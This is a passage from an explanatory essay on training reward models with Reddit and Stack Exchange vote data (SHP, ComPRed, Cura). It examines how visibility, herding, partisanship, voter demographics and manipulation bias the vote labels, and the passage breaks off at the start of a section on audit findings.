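Academic groups also trained open reward models on SHP. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) built one called UltraRM and used it to improve a chat model. SHP supplied 198,556 of its 749,702 training pairs, or 26%. A version trained only on GPT-4's ratings correctly predicted 68.4% of SHP's labels, and the full version, which added SHP and two other human datasets, predicted 73.7%. Training on GPT-4's ratings alone was therefore enough to produce most of UltraRM's accuracy on Reddit votes. *RLHF Workflow* (2024) included 93,301 SHP pairs in the training data for another open reward model.

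Google's known use of forum votes was an experiment in which Sidahmed, Phatale and colleagues trained a reward model on SHP and used it to train a version of PaLM 2 (*Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2024). A larger PaLM 2 model rated the trained model's answers above a baseline's 63.0% of the time. Banerjee and colleagues, by contrast, found that training on SHP made three other models less helpful. The two studies used different models and judges, so it is hard to tell why their results differ, but SHP's effect on helpfulness clearly varies.

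Qwen also tried WorldPM in its internal training process. Scores rose on all of the company's own tests, for example from 56.6 to 64.5 on coding and from 73.5 to 78.1 on creative writing. The paper doesn't say that any released Qwen chatbot was trained this way.

### Who still uses it in 2026

Researchers still use the SHP dataset. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) and *Pref-CTRL* (2026) both evaluate new alignment methods on it, and *Pref-CTRL* uses 1,000 randomly chosen test pairs.

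Other researchers collect new vote data. *PrefPalette* (2025) took about 6.8 million pairs from 680 subreddits to model each community's preferences. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) includes a model that predicts votes on Stack Exchange's mathematics site. It also notes that popular posts get copied around the web, so in any study of this kind a language model may recognize a popular answer from its earlier training instead of evaluating the text.

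Of the 2026 projects, *LLUMI* (2026) has the most direct bearing on values. It trains a model to draft supportive replies to people seeking mental health help on Reddit. It uses comment scores to choose examples for the model to imitate, then applies DPO to 4,390 preference pairs. Some pairs set a higher-scoring comment against a lower-scoring one from the same thread. In others, one of the two top human comments is the preferred reply and the model's own attempt is the rejected one. A further round of DPO uses human evaluations, which gave the researchers a chance to correct what the model had learned from votes. I think this was a wise precaution, since a reply to someone in distress can easily imply a judgment about what they owe their family or whether they are to blame.

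Raw public datasets seem to matter less for the strongest open reward models than they once did. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports training reward models on nearly all the popular open preference datasets, both separately and combined. None of these models did as well as one trained on the developers' own curated mixture. The comparison doesn't isolate forum votes, so it shows only that adding more preference pairs isn't enough.

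These papers don't show whether the leading laboratories still use forum votes. Anthropic's paper describes research models from 2021, Google's describes an experiment, and neither shows what went into the current Claude or Gemini models. The sources reviewed here also don't show whether OpenAI has trained its GPT models on forum votes. If one of these chatbots gives a moral opinion that matches Reddit's, that is weak evidence that it was trained on votes, because it could have learned the opinion from ordinary text or from hired annotators.

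## What moves a vote count besides moral approval?

A comment's score depends on what readers think of it, but also on how many people see it, when they see it, and its current score. A reward model receives only the text as input, so it matters whether these influences favor a particular kind of text.

Suppose readers would choose answer A over answer B 80% of the time, but accidents of timing flip one label in five at random. The share of pairs that A wins is then

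$$0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$$

With enough pairs, a model still learns that people prefer A, but it underestimates how strongly, because random noise reduces the Bradley–Terry difference between the two rewards from 1.39 to 0.75. More data stops this noise from reversing the order of the answers. Systematic bias is worse because more data doesn't correct it. If the first people to vote on a thread usually like blunt answers, those answers win more often than they should, and more data only increases the model's confidence that people prefer them.

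### Being seen

People pay most attention to whatever is near the top of a page. In *Consumers and Curators*, Glenski, Pennycuff and Weninger (2017) recorded a year of activity by 309 Reddit users who had installed a browser extension. The users were about four times as likely to interact with the top post in a list as with the tenth.

A prominent position on the page also raises an article's final score. *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators* (2015) compares articles on Hacker News, a technology news site, that entered the ranking within 30 minutes of submission and had exactly three upvotes at that point. Those that first appeared on the front page gained 57 more upvotes on average than those that did not. Their starting position depended on the scores and ages of the other articles at that moment, so a difference in quality is unlikely to explain the gap.

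*Content Quality vs. Attention Allocation* (2024) found that the earliest comments in the Reddit mental health forums it studied tended to receive more upvotes, despite being of lower quality. The first 30% of comments on a post did better even after the researchers accounted for the extra time those comments had to collect votes.

A reward model's input doesn't include when a comment was posted, so the advantage of posting early biases the model only if early comments differ in their text from late ones, which they probably do. An answer written in two minutes is likely to be short and to give a first reaction, which on a moral question is often a quick verdict.

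Stack Exchange sorts answers by votes by default, which makes it hard to tell whether readers respond to an answer's position or to its score. *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms* (Dev, Karahalios and Sundaram, 2019) uses instrumental variables to estimate these effects, along with the effect of the reputation of the answer's author. An instrument for reputation, for example, must change the author's reputation and affect votes on the answer only through that change. One candidate was the total number of views on the questions the author had answered.

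Compared with these estimates, ordinary regression understated the effect of an answer's initial position by a factor of up to 1.9 and the effect of the author's gold badges by a factor of 1.6 to 2.2. It overstated the effect of early votes by a factor of 1.8 to 2.3. The estimates depend on assumptions about the instruments that nobody can fully test, but they suggest that on Stack Exchange, position and reputation matter more, and herding matters less, than simple correlations imply.

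Reputation can bias what a model learns from votes if established members write in a recognizable way. This may be harmless on a mathematics site, where those members probably know more mathematics, but on ethical questions the model could learn to prefer the moral views of people who have been on the site for years. This seems less of a problem on Reddit, where *Talking to the crowd* (2015) found that the author's reputation was not a dominant factor in predicting which comments score highly.

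### Does SHP's time rule solve the visibility problem?

SHP includes a pair only if the later comment scored higher, so the winner's lead can't come from a head start. In an invented example of 100 pairs, readers would prefer the later comment in 50 and the earlier one in the other 50. When the later comment is preferred, it wins only 30 times because the earlier one had a head start. When the earlier comment is preferred, it wins 45 times, and the later one wins 5 times through a lucky burst of votes. Labeling all 100 pairs by score gives 25 wrong labels. The time rule keeps only the 35 pairs that the later comment won, of which 5 have the wrong label, so the error rate falls from 25% to 14%.

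The rule can't detect the remaining errors. Suppose someone comments half an hour after the first reply, and five people upvote the new comment within minutes. It moves to the top of the page just before most readers arrive. More people may then see it than see the first reply, although the rule assumes the opposite.

If such bursts happen at random, they add noise. But the people who read new material may not be typical voters. *GuessTheKarma* (Glenski, Stoddard and colleagues, 2018) asked players of an online game about their Reddit habits. Of those who answered, 63% said they voted on posts, but only 13% said they voted in the section for new ones. If a similarly small group casts the first votes on comments and favors a certain kind of moral answer, the bursts will favor that answer too.

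Earlier comments don't have an advantage in every forum either. *Identifying the social signals that drive online discussions* (2017) found that later comments tended to score higher in r/AskReddit, r/science, r/4chan and r/news, while the other communities in the study showed the opposite pattern. None of those four is in SHP, but the rule still needs checking in each forum, because where later comments have the advantage, it would select the pairs that timing distorts.

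*Talking to the crowd* controls for timing differently, by comparing ten consecutive comments from a short period in the same thread. All ten have had a similar amount of time to collect votes, and an earlier comment can win. This method would probably be a better basis for a dataset of moral answers, though it would supply fewer pairs and wouldn't prevent early votes from influencing later ones.

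### Herding

The best-known evidence of herding comes from *Social Influence Bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013), an experiment on a news site the researchers agreed not to name, where users vote comments up or down much as they do on Reddit. The experiment ran from December 2010 to May 2011, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Science Shows How Reddit Users Are Like Sheep*, and covered 101,281 comments. As soon as someone posted a comment, the researchers randomly gave it a false upvote, a false downvote, or no vote. A news report in Observatório da Imprensa gives totals of 4,049 false upvotes and 1,942 false downvotes. Random assignment separates the effect of earlier votes from the quality of the comment, since a comment with a high score may simply be a good one.

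The first person to see a comment with a false upvote was 32% more likely to upvote it than the first person to see an untouched comment. Viewers were no more likely to downvote it, so downvotes didn't offset the false upvote. These comments ended with scores 25% higher on average and were 30% more likely to reach a score of 10, on a site where the average score was 1.9 (MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Problem With Online Ratings*).

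False downvotes had no lasting effect on the average score. They attracted further downvotes, but even more upvotes from people who seemed to think the comment had been treated unfairly. Users of the site could mark one another as friends or enemies, and an author's friends were especially likely to upvote a falsely downvoted comment.

MIT News reports that positive herding also varied by topic, appearing on stories about politics, business, and culture and society, but not on economics, IT, fun or general news. Many contested moral questions arise in politics and culture, so herding may affect moral threads more than technical ones. That is a guess from a few broad categories on one site, and the experiment didn't classify comments as moral or non-moral.

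Herding could mean that a visible score attracts more voters, or that it changes how people vote. Taylor (2013) explains in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* that the researchers separated the two by following the same users over time. The false votes drew more people into voting, but the researchers found little sign that these votes attracted a different type of person. The proportion of upvotes within groups of users also changed, so some people seem to have judged a comment differently because of its score.

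Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, ran similar experiments on Reddit itself. Between September 2013 and January 2014, their program randomly gave new posts and comments an upvote, a downvote or no vote, and recorded the scores four days later. The table shows the change in the average final score, excluding the researchers' own vote.

| Experiment | After a false upvote | After a false downvote |
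|---|---|---|
| Muchnik and colleagues, comments | +25% | No significant change |
| Glenski and Weninger, posts | +11.02% | −5.15% |
| Glenski and Weninger, comments | No significant change | −37.4% |

The Reddit result for comments is nearly the reverse of the earlier experiment's. Glenski and Weninger attribute this to visibility. Reddit showed only the top 200 comments in a thread by default, so one downvote could be enough to hide a comment from most readers. The site in the earlier experiment listed comments by recency, so a downvote didn't move them.

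However, the comment result is weaker than the post result. The program was equally likely to choose each treatment, yet the final data contains 35,704 comments with a false upvote, 31,830 with a false downvote and 28,952 with neither. Chance would almost never produce such unequal groups, so comments may have dropped out of the data at different rates depending on the treatment.

If the downvote effect is real, one early downvote from someone who disagrees could push a comment expressing an unpopular moral view out of sight before sympathetic readers arrive. If the comment's score then stayed below 2, SHP would exclude it. The direction of the resulting bias would depend on the first voters' moral views, and the bias would not be visible in the dataset.

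### Do people herd on moral judgments?

*Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (Chen, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seeing other people's judgments changes one's own, with 2,159 participants and 135 dilemmas from AITA. Participants judged whether the person who posted the dilemma was at fault and rated their confidence. Some then saw what share of Reddit commenters agreed and disagreed with them, and everyone judged again. In the control group, which saw nothing about other people's judgments, 5.3% of judgments weakened, meaning the participant changed sides or became less confident. Among those who saw the commenters' split, 15.9% weakened. Where participants had room to become more confident, 8.6% did so in the control group, compared with 25.9% among those who saw the split.

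In one experiment, participants saw only percentages showing how commenters' opinions split, with no arguments. The larger the share of commenters who disagreed with a participant, the more likely the participant was to waver, so other people's opinions clearly can move moral judgments. That would favor majority views. But most participants didn't change their judgment at all, and a Reddit score is less informative than those percentages because it doesn't show how the votes split.

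In *Influence of the majority group on individual judgments in online spontaneous conversations*, Goglia, Vega and Gandelli (2025) analyzed more than 6,000 Reddit threads about everyday dilemmas. After the forum revealed the majority verdict, new commenters tended not to adopt it. They also gave fewer verdicts and used more persuasive language.

The two findings are compatible. Chen and colleagues randomly assigned people to conditions and asked all of them for a second judgment, whereas Goglia and colleagues could observe only people who chose to comment. Someone who agrees with the announced verdict has little reason to write another comment and may just upvote an existing one. People who disagree would then be overrepresented among commenters, even if most readers were conforming.

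### How far can a label be trusted?

According to Stanford's documentation, SHP's labels may differ from the result of independent voting, and it is unclear whether herding changes people's preferences temporarily or permanently. *GuessTheKarma* suggests how large the difference could be, though it used images instead of comments. Players saw two images from the same subreddit without their scores and chose the one they preferred. About 50 people judged each of the 400 pairs. The majority chose the image with the higher score 68% of the time, and nearly 90% of the time when one image was in its subreddit's top 5% and the other in the bottom half.

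Not all of the disagreement comes from herding, because the players were different people from the original voters and often judged the images years later. Still, the result supports Stanford's advice to prefer pairs with a large lead. A 25% lift would take a comment from 100 to 125, enough to overtake another at 110 but far from double its original score. For comments with scores that high, a minimum ratio of 2 should remove most of the labels that a single stray vote could reverse. It gives less protection when several early voters share the same opinion.

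Since 2013, Reddit has let moderators hide comment scores for a period after posting, to reduce bandwagon voting. But SHP doesn't record which threads hid their scores, so a developer can't select those threads.

Votes may also influence which answers people write. In an experiment with 22,856 Stack Overflow users, Wachs, Röseler and colleagues (*Good Question!*, 2026) upvoted randomly chosen new questions. Over the next four weeks, 28.8% of the users who received upvotes asked another question, compared with 27.1% of the others, and 18.4% answered another user's question, compared with 16.3%. They also cite earlier work finding that Reddit's Gold awards led recipients to post more, and to post content similar to what had earned the award. If moral answers work the same way, a forum that rewards one kind of answer will gradually have more of that kind to vote on.

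### Voting without reading

The 309 users in *Consumers and Curators* voted on 41,540 posts, and 73% of the time they hadn't first opened the post's content or its comments. Almost a third of the voters opened either one less than 20% of the time, which means many votes on posts are based on the title alone.

This affects SHP mainly through its choice of threads, since it uses posts with high scores. People voting on a comment, by contrast, usually have its full text in front of them, but they may not have read the post it answers. In a sample of AITA threads from *Analysis of Moral Judgement on Reddit* (Botzer, Gu and Weninger, 2021), posts average 381 words and comments 57, so readers can easily read a comment and skip the post.

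Careless votes are probably mostly noise on practical questions, but on moral questions they could favor answers that sound right to someone who has read only the title. In the invented thread about the son and his father, a reader who sees only that a man refuses to help his sick father may upvote the comment about duty, while someone who reads that the father left when his son was nine may not. Careless votes would then favor general principles over answers that depend on the details of the case. Nobody has measured this effect for comments, but it could change which moral answer gets the most votes.

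### Manipulation and machine-written comments

The herding experiments also show how easily outsiders can add votes. The data Glenski and Weninger analyzed included about 129,000 votes cast by their program, and they were confident that Reddit counted them all. Wachs and colleagues upvoted thousands of questions in 2022, and the votes stood until the researchers deleted their accounts several months after the experiment. Both groups spread their votes at random, which probably made the votes harder to notice than a campaign for one cause.

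People who manipulate votes for a purpose target particular comments, so their votes bias a preference dataset instead of only adding noise, as random false votes would. In vote brigading, a group agrees to vote the same way on a thread. If the group has a moral or political cause, its votes tilt the data toward its position. Removing the false votes later doesn't fully repair the damage, because real users may already have followed them. MIT Sloan Management Review makes this point about fake product reviews, and it applies equally to comments.

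Automated accounts can exploit the advantage of early posting. In *Content Quality vs. Attention Allocation*, comments from the first half hour made up 6.00% of the total, and 4.35% after the researchers removed Reddit's official bots. They suspected other bots had written some of the remaining early comments. SHP's time rule gives some protection, since the first comment in a thread can't be the preferred one.

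Machine-written comments are harder to deal with because they can resemble good human answers. In April 2025, the moderators of r/changemyview disclosed that University of Zurich researchers had secretly posted AI-written comments there for months to test how persuasive they were. SHP uses only posts from before 2023, and ChatGPT appeared at the end of November 2022, so the dataset probably contains very little AI-written text. Anyone collecting votes from the forum today can't assume the same. If AI-written comments win votes, a reward model trained on those votes may learn the moral values expressed in another model's text as if they were human preferences. This tilt would grow as more people post such comments.

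### Sympathy and outrage

Botzer and colleagues provide the most relevant evidence about moral emotion and votes. They trained a classifier on AITA comments to recognize, with 89% accuracy, whether a commenter thinks the poster is in the right. They then applied it to the highest-scoring comment on each post from 2018 in ten other subreddits, including r/changemyview and r/legaladvice. Posts scored higher when that comment took the poster's side.

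Votes determine both a post's score and which comment counts as the verdict, so readers who like a poster may upvote both the post and the comment that defends them. The researchers argue that being judged in the right causes the higher score, but their evidence, that people write a post before anyone votes on it, doesn't show this. The correlation still matters for SHP, which started from each subreddit's highest-scoring posts. Its threads therefore probably contain too many posters the forum thought were right and too few it criticized.

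A preference for answers that defend the poster could change the moral content of the preferred answer more directly than the other influences on votes discussed here. A model trained mostly on threads where the top-voted answer defends the poster could learn that people prefer to hear they have done nothing wrong. The effect may be smaller on r/changemyview, where posters ask others to argue against them.

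When Botzer and colleagues read the Reddit comments, they noticed that those defending a poster often expressed outrage at the other person in the story. They didn't count how often this happened or test whether an angry comment earns more votes than a calm one with the same verdict. They suggest that outrage works differently on Facebook and Twitter, where algorithms spread news headlines that provoke it, than in the Reddit posts they studied, which are mostly personal stories. Evidence from Facebook and Twitter is therefore a poor guide to what Reddit voters reward.

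Stanford chose well-moderated subreddits with policies against harassment and bigotry, so SHP should contain less open hostility than Reddit as a whole. But those policies wouldn't remove a comment that condemns the absent father on his son's behalf. If voters reward such comments, a model could learn to blame people based on only one side of the story.

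## Whose judgment do the votes carry?

A comment's score reflects the judgment of people who use the site, open the thread and vote. They aren't a random sample of the public, and a developer who downloads the scores can't find out who they were, because Reddit shows a user's votes only if that user chooses to make them public.

### Who uses Reddit

SHP contains only posts from before 2023, so its votes came mostly from an earlier Reddit membership. Pew Research Center's *Who uses YouTube, WhatsApp and Reddit*, a table of figures from 2021, is a closer guide to those voters than Pew's more recent survey. That survey, of 5,511 American adults in the first half of 2026, found that 25% use Reddit.

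| Group of US adults | Used Reddit in 2021 | Use Reddit in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 23% | 27% |
| Women | 12% | 23% |
| Ages 18–29 | 36% | 40% |
| Ages 30–49 | 22% | 35% |
| Ages 50–64 | 10% | 18% |
| Ages 65 and over | 3% | 6% |
| High school or less | 9% | 12% |
| Some college | 20% | 27% |
| College graduates | 26% | 36% |

Since there are about as many men as women, roughly two thirds of American Reddit users were men in 2021, compared with a little over half now. Some of that change may come from the survey method, because Pew Research Center used to interview people by phone and now also uses the web and mail. Its *Americans’ Social Media Use 2025* (2025) advises caution when comparing results from before and after the switch. Still, a model trained on SHP probably learned from a more male Reddit than today's.

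Reddit's users also lean Democratic. In 2026, 32% of Democrats and Democratic leaners use the site, compared with 20% of Republicans and Republican leaners. If the two groups are about equal in size, Reddit has eight Democratic users for every five Republican users.

People who regularly get news on Reddit are a more distinctive group. Pew Research Center's *Demographic profiles of regular social media news consumers in the United States* (2025) found that 67% were men, 63% leaned Democratic and 34% leaned Republican. Only 2% were 65 or older. An older Pew survey also found a liberal lean, with 47% of Reddit's news users calling themselves liberal and 13% conservative. But Pew's *Social Media and News Fact Sheet* (2026) found that only 9% of American adults, about a third of those who use Reddit, regularly get news there. Their profile is probably a better guide to who votes in political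 threads than to who votes in threads about family quarrels.

Age may matter more in a family quarrel. In the invented thread about the son and his father, most voters would be closer in age to the son than to his sick, elderly father. Income could matter too, because 36% of adults in households earning $100,000 or more use Reddit, compared with 16% of those in households earning below $30,000. Advice to pay someone else's rent for three months is easier to like if you could afford to follow it.

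These figures cover only Americans, so they provide no evidence about voters in other countries. They also describe the whole site, and a single forum can have a very different membership, as r/AskWomen presumably does. This makes them weak evidence about who votes on r/changemyview or AITA.

Even a moderate majority can have a large effect on the labels. Suppose 100 people vote on two opposed answers to a political question, and 62 belong to one side. If everyone upvotes their own side's answer and downvotes the other, the scores by SHP's formula are 25 and −23. The second score is below SHP's minimum, so that answer doesn't enter the dataset. If people upvote their own side's answer and ignore the other, the scores are 63 and 39, and both answers can enter. Real voters are surely less partisan, but the example shows why it matters how readily people downvote.

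### Who votes

The *Cura* project trained a curation model on public voting records. Its sample contains 1,966,122 individual votes on 518,798 posts in 18 subreddits, and 74% of those votes were upvotes. The most active 10% of users cast 86% of the votes, so on average each of them voted about 55 times as often as someone in the other 90%.

A few people can't give a post a score of 400 without creating extra accounts, but the same habitual voters can vote in many threads. A dataset drawn from thousands of threads may therefore reflect the opinions of far fewer people than its vote totals suggest. This matters mainly if habitual voters' moral views differ from other people's, because a reward model will mostly learn the views of habitual voters and will learn nothing from people who read without voting.

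The sampled users may not be typical of Reddit. They chose to make their votes public through a setting that now appears only on Reddit's old profile page, and people who find it are probably more enthusiastic about Reddit than most users. They may also hesitate to upvote unpopular moral opinions because others can see their votes.

The choice of forums is another problem. More than half of the votes come from r/politics, and a person who votes mainly outside the 18 subreddits would look inactive in this data. The votes are also on posts, whereas preference datasets use votes on comments. Voting on r/changemyview is probably far from even, but the share of votes cast by 10% of voters there may not be exactly 86%.

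### Do people vote for their own side?

People say they do, at least on contested questions, according to a survey by Zhao and colleagues. *Cura* has evidence closer to actual behaviour. It took 500 posts from each of six political subreddits and estimated how different groups of users would vote on all of them. The r/Conservative group, for example, was made up of people who had voted there at least five times and had upvoted at least 70% of the time.

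They then calculated the correlation between the groups' upvote rates. A correlation of 1 would mean that the rates rise and fall together perfectly, and a negative correlation would mean that posts popular with one group tend to be unpopular with the other.

| Group | Correlation with r/Liberal voters | Correlation with r/Conservative voters |
|---|---|---|
| r/democrats voters | 0.96 | −0.26 |
| r/Republican voters | −0.01 | 0.84 |
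| Randomly chosen users | 0.88 | 0.00 |
| r/Conservative voters | −0.34 | 1 |

Random users liked much the same posts as r/Liberal voters, but a post's popularity with r/Conservative voters didn't predict how random users would receive it. So a conservative contribution to a general political forum may not meet active hostility, but it doesn't get the advantage a liberal one gets. It would probably do worse in a forum dominated by liberals.

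These correlations likely exaggerate the divide. Many of the votes are the model's predictions. The researchers also selected each group for liking posts in its own subreddit, then included posts from that subreddit in the comparison. The random users came from a pool in which most of the votes were from r/politics, which leans left.

The groups agreed much more on less political material. The researchers also compared votes on 500 r/teenagers posts by users of that forum who were active in r/Feminism, r/MensRights, r/LesbianActually or r/gay. The correlations between groups ranged from 0.61 to 0.84.

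A small experiment tested whether people can see these differences. Twenty participants each looked at 15 pairs of feeds and tried to identify the one a given group had chosen. They were right 84.7% of the time. Everyone could tell the r/worldnews feed chosen by r/india members from the one chosen by r/france members. Participants found it harder to tell the r/Liberal version from ordinary r/worldnews. The researchers thought this was probably because Reddit already leans liberal.

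Individuals within a forum also vote differently. In a test with equal numbers of upvotes and downvotes, a model that predicted each post's majority vote was right 66.0% of the time, compared with 82.0% for *Cura*'s full model, which was also given the voter's identity.

### What happens when a model knows the community

Kumar and colleagues tested community differences on a much larger scale with ComPRed, their dataset of about 1.4 million pairs from 187 subreddits. They followed SHP's time rule, required the preferred comment to have at least twice the other's score, took at most five pairs from each thread, and kept only English posts that a classifier labeled as questions.

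Their method, ComPO, puts the subreddit's name in front of the question. The reward for an answer can then depend on the community $c$ as well as on the text, and the Bradley–Terry model becomes

$$P(A \succ B \mid c) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A(c) - r_B(c))}}$$

A model can predict that r/AskALiberal will prefer answer A and r/Conservative will prefer answer B only if it is given the forum's name. Otherwise, it must make the same prediction for every forum when the question and the two answers are the same.

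Besides training reward models with and without the subreddit's name, the researchers used DPO to train two versions of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to write answers, only one of which was given the name. They then gave GPT-4 the subreddit's name, a question from it and an answer from each version, and had it predict which answer would get more upvotes. They also gave the ComPO model the name of a random subreddit on the same broad topic and compared its answers with those it wrote when given the right name.

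| Topic | Reward accuracy without name | Reward accuracy with name | ComPO's wins against DPO without names | Wrong name's wins against right name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender and sexuality | 63.3% | 64.5% | 55.0% | 46.1% |
| Politics | 63.4% | 64.2% | 59.7% | 41.2% |
| History | 64.1% | 65.2% | 62.3% | 43.8% |
| Finance | 65.7% | 66.0% | 56.7% | 47.8% |
| Science | 66.1% | 66.2% | 55.6% | 44.2% |

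Including the community's name helped on every topic, and with the wrong name the answers always did worse in GPT-4's evaluations. The drop was largest on politics, as one would expect if political communities want different answers.

The model seems to have learned these differences from the comparisons, not just from popular comments. For models trained only to imitate preferred answers, adding the subreddit's name made little difference except on history. On politics, the version with the name won 50.4% of the time. The name became useful only when training also included rejected answers.

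However, ComPO's lead over ordinary DPO in direct comparisons looks larger than the other results would suggest. On politics, GPT-4 preferred ComPO to the unnamed imitation model 59.9% of the time, and preferred DPO to that model 58.2% of the time. By the Bradley–Terry formula, ComPO should then beat DPO about 51.8% of the time, but it won 59.7%. The formula is only an approximation, and GPT-4's choices may not be consistent. Perhaps an answer's fit with the named forum affected GPT-4's choice only when it compared two similar answers. Either way, the 59.7% probably overstates how much the name contributed.

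### What the human judges measured

Kumar and colleagues also asked people to compare ComPO's answers with the DPO model's on about 30 questions from each of eight subreddits. Overall, the judges chose ComPO's answer 46.5% of the time and the DPO model's 37.1%, and called the rest ties. The largest gap they highlight was on r/Conservative, where ComPO won by 50.6% to 27.6%. ComPO also won on r/AskWomen, by 51.1% to 36.7%, but the results on the history forums were mixed.

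Some of the answers differ morally. A user of r/AskALiberal asked whether racial profiling at airports is acceptable. The model that wasn't given the subreddit's name called it pragmatic, not racist, and then argued against profiling by race. ComPO answered that the government shouldn't search people because of their race, but does. The judges unanimously preferred ComPO's answer. The researchers chose this example from the unanimous cases, so it doesn't show how common such differences are.

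The judges guessed what a community would upvote, though many didn't belong to it. The researchers couldn't recruit enough members, so they also hired active Reddit users who resembled members, such as women for r/AskWomen and people with conservative beliefs for r/Conservative. Only 58% of the judges used the subreddit they were judging at least occasionally. The others had to browse it for five to ten minutes, paying attention to the upvotes. The researchers told everyone to set aside their own preferences and, if unsure, to imagine a typical member.

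A judge who knew the subreddit's name but had a crude idea of conservatives could reward a crude imitation of one. GPT-4 also knew the name and might do the same. The evaluation shows that ComPO's answers better matched what an informed outsider would expect, which is weaker evidence than votes from the community itself.

The r/Conservative result also rests on a small sample of 87 judgments, of which 44 favoured ComPO, 24 favoured the other model and 19 were ties. Agreement between judges was modest, at 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That figure may overstate agreement, because when more than three people judged a batch, the researchers kept the three who agreed most.

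Part of ComPO's lead may come from coherence rather than values. Fewer of its answers were marked as gibberish by at least one judge (14.2%, compared with 18.8% for the other model). If knowing the subreddit only helped the model write coherent answers, it would win more often without having learned anything about what conservatives think is right.

### Do communities differ in values, or mostly agree?

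On political pairs, the reward model was already 13.4 percentage points better than guessing when it wasn't given the community's name, and adding the name improved it by only 0.8 points. The results could mean that communities have different values that a model can learn only if it knows whose votes it is predicting. They could also mean that votes mostly reward the same things in every community, which would explain why the name added so little.

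Kumar and colleagues favour the first explanation, arguing that the subreddit's name is often redundant because the question already reveals where someone posted it. They found some support for this. The harder it was for a classifier to guess the subreddit from the question, the more likely ComPO was to beat the baseline. The effect is small, though. They estimate that if ComPO and the baseline were evenly matched on questions where the classifier was certain of the correct subreddit, ComPO would win about 52.7% of the time on questions where it gave the correct subreddit only a 1% probability.

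A better reason to doubt the second explanation is that ComPRed always compares two comments from the same thread. People who answer a question on r/Conservative are mostly writing for conservatives, so both comments may already express the forum's values. The votes would then depend on which comment is clearer or funnier, and a model could predict them without any information about those values. *Cura* showed the same posts to different groups and found a large political divide.

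Yet the gains from naming the community don't closely match how much communities disagree about morals. The name helped reward models almost as much on history as on gender, although r/AskHistorians and r/history differ mainly in how much evidence they demand. The history test has only 714 pairs, however, so its gain amounts to about eight more correct predictions. Giving the wrong name also did more harm on science than on gender, presumably because a question for one kind of scientist got an answer suited to another.

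Communities probably share much of their taste in answers, and their values probably diverge most on political subjects. The shared taste could come from shared morals, but it may be mostly a liking for clear, relevant answers, as the Qwen team's success with votes on mathematics suggests. To separate these two explanations, researchers would need to show members of several communities the same pairs of moral answers, with scores hidden, and compare their choices.

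### The echo-chamber worry

If communities do have different values, a model given information about a community can tell its members what they already believe. Kumar and colleagues warn that such a model could learn a community's stereotypes, narrow the range of views users see, and deepen social divisions. It could also alienate members who disagree with the majority.

An example from the ComPO paper shows how this could happen. A user of r/Conservative asked for a news source that is right about 90% of the time. The model that wasn't given the subreddit's name recommended sources including CNN, the *New York Times* and the BBC. ComPO recommended *Reason*, *National Review*, Bloomberg and Fox News, and the judges unanimously thought its answer would be more popular. But the user had asked about accuracy, and popularity on r/Conservative is poor evidence of that.

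The researchers reply that ComPO is a prototype and that a system for real users would need more safeguards. They suggest combining community preferences with answers that present several points of view, giving users control over personalization, and being open about how it works. These suggestions are sensible, but the experiments didn't test whether they would prevent the problem.

Leaving out the forum names also introduces a bias, because larger forums then have more influence on what the model learns. ComPRed has 11,551 training pairs from r/SandersForPresident, a forum for supporters of left-wing senator Bernie Sanders, and 2,937 from r/Conservative. Kumar and colleagues argue that naming the community can help less dominant groups, and the results for r/Conservative and r/AskWomen give this some support.

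ComPO helps people less when they disagree with their own community. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats each subreddit as if all its members had the same preferences. A conservative who disagrees with most of r/Conservative on a moral question could be worse off with ComPO than with the ordinary model, because ComPO has learned the subreddit's majority answer more precisely.

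## What have audits of vote-based data found?

Researchers audit a preference dataset by looking for traits that separate the preferred answers from the rejected ones. Audits of Reddit votes have found that voters tend to reward direct, informal answers, and not especially polite ones. The audits show much less about moral values, because nobody seems to have tested whether voters favour one side of a moral question.

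### What a dataset can measure

In the most detailed audit, *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) examine seven preference datasets, including SHP-2. They call a preference measurable if the two responses in a pair often differ in that respect, and expressed if the difference also predicts which response people chose.

If both commenters in the invented thread about the son and his father tell the son to help, the votes can't show whether readers think he should. That preference is measurable if one commenter says he should help and the other says he shouldn't, but the dataset reflects it only if one of those answers tends to win across many similar threads.

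SHP's minimum score excludes moral views that most voters disliked. The dataset may therefore contain the least evidence about the moral views a forum holds most firmly.

An audit can also describe what a dataset contains without showing which answers people preferred. *Value Imprint* (Obi, Pant and colleagues, 2024) audited three datasets not built on forum votes. Its team labelled 6,501 examples from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of conversations about helpfulness and harm, and trained a classifier to label the rest. Most examples concerned information or knowledge, and only 3.1% of the hand-labelled ones concerned justice or rights. The classifier put justice and rights at 1.76% of both the chosen and the rejected conversations, so this part of the audit does not show a preference for or against them. The classifier also read at most 128 tokens. The two versions of an HH-RLHF conversation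 are identical up to the last reply, so in a long conversation it may never have reached the part that differed.

### How the audit finds traits nobody specified

Most earlier audits tested traits that the researchers had chosen in advance, such as length or politeness. Movva and colleagues wanted to find traits they hadn't thought of. They converted each response in a pair into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its content, and subtracted one embedding from the other.

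They then train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that learns to reconstruct this difference using only about four of its 32 features for each pair. This restriction encourages each feature to represent a recognizable difference, such as one response using slang and the other not.

A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and writes a short description of the feature. A second model uses the description to label 300 other pairs, and the researchers discard the feature if those labels don't reliably match its values.

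The last step connects each feature to people's choices. For a feature with value $z$ and a difference in word count $\ell$, the researchers fit

$$P(\text{A preferred}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\alpha + \beta z + \gamma \ell)}}$$

Here $\alpha$ is a constant, $\beta$ measures the feature's effect, and $\gamma$ measures the effect of length. Without the length term, any trait common in long answers would seem popular whenever voters like long answers.

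The researchers report each effect as the difference between response A's win rate when A shows more of the trait and its win rate when response B does. An effect of +10% therefore means that the response with more of the trait wins about 55% of the time.

### What Reddit's votes reward

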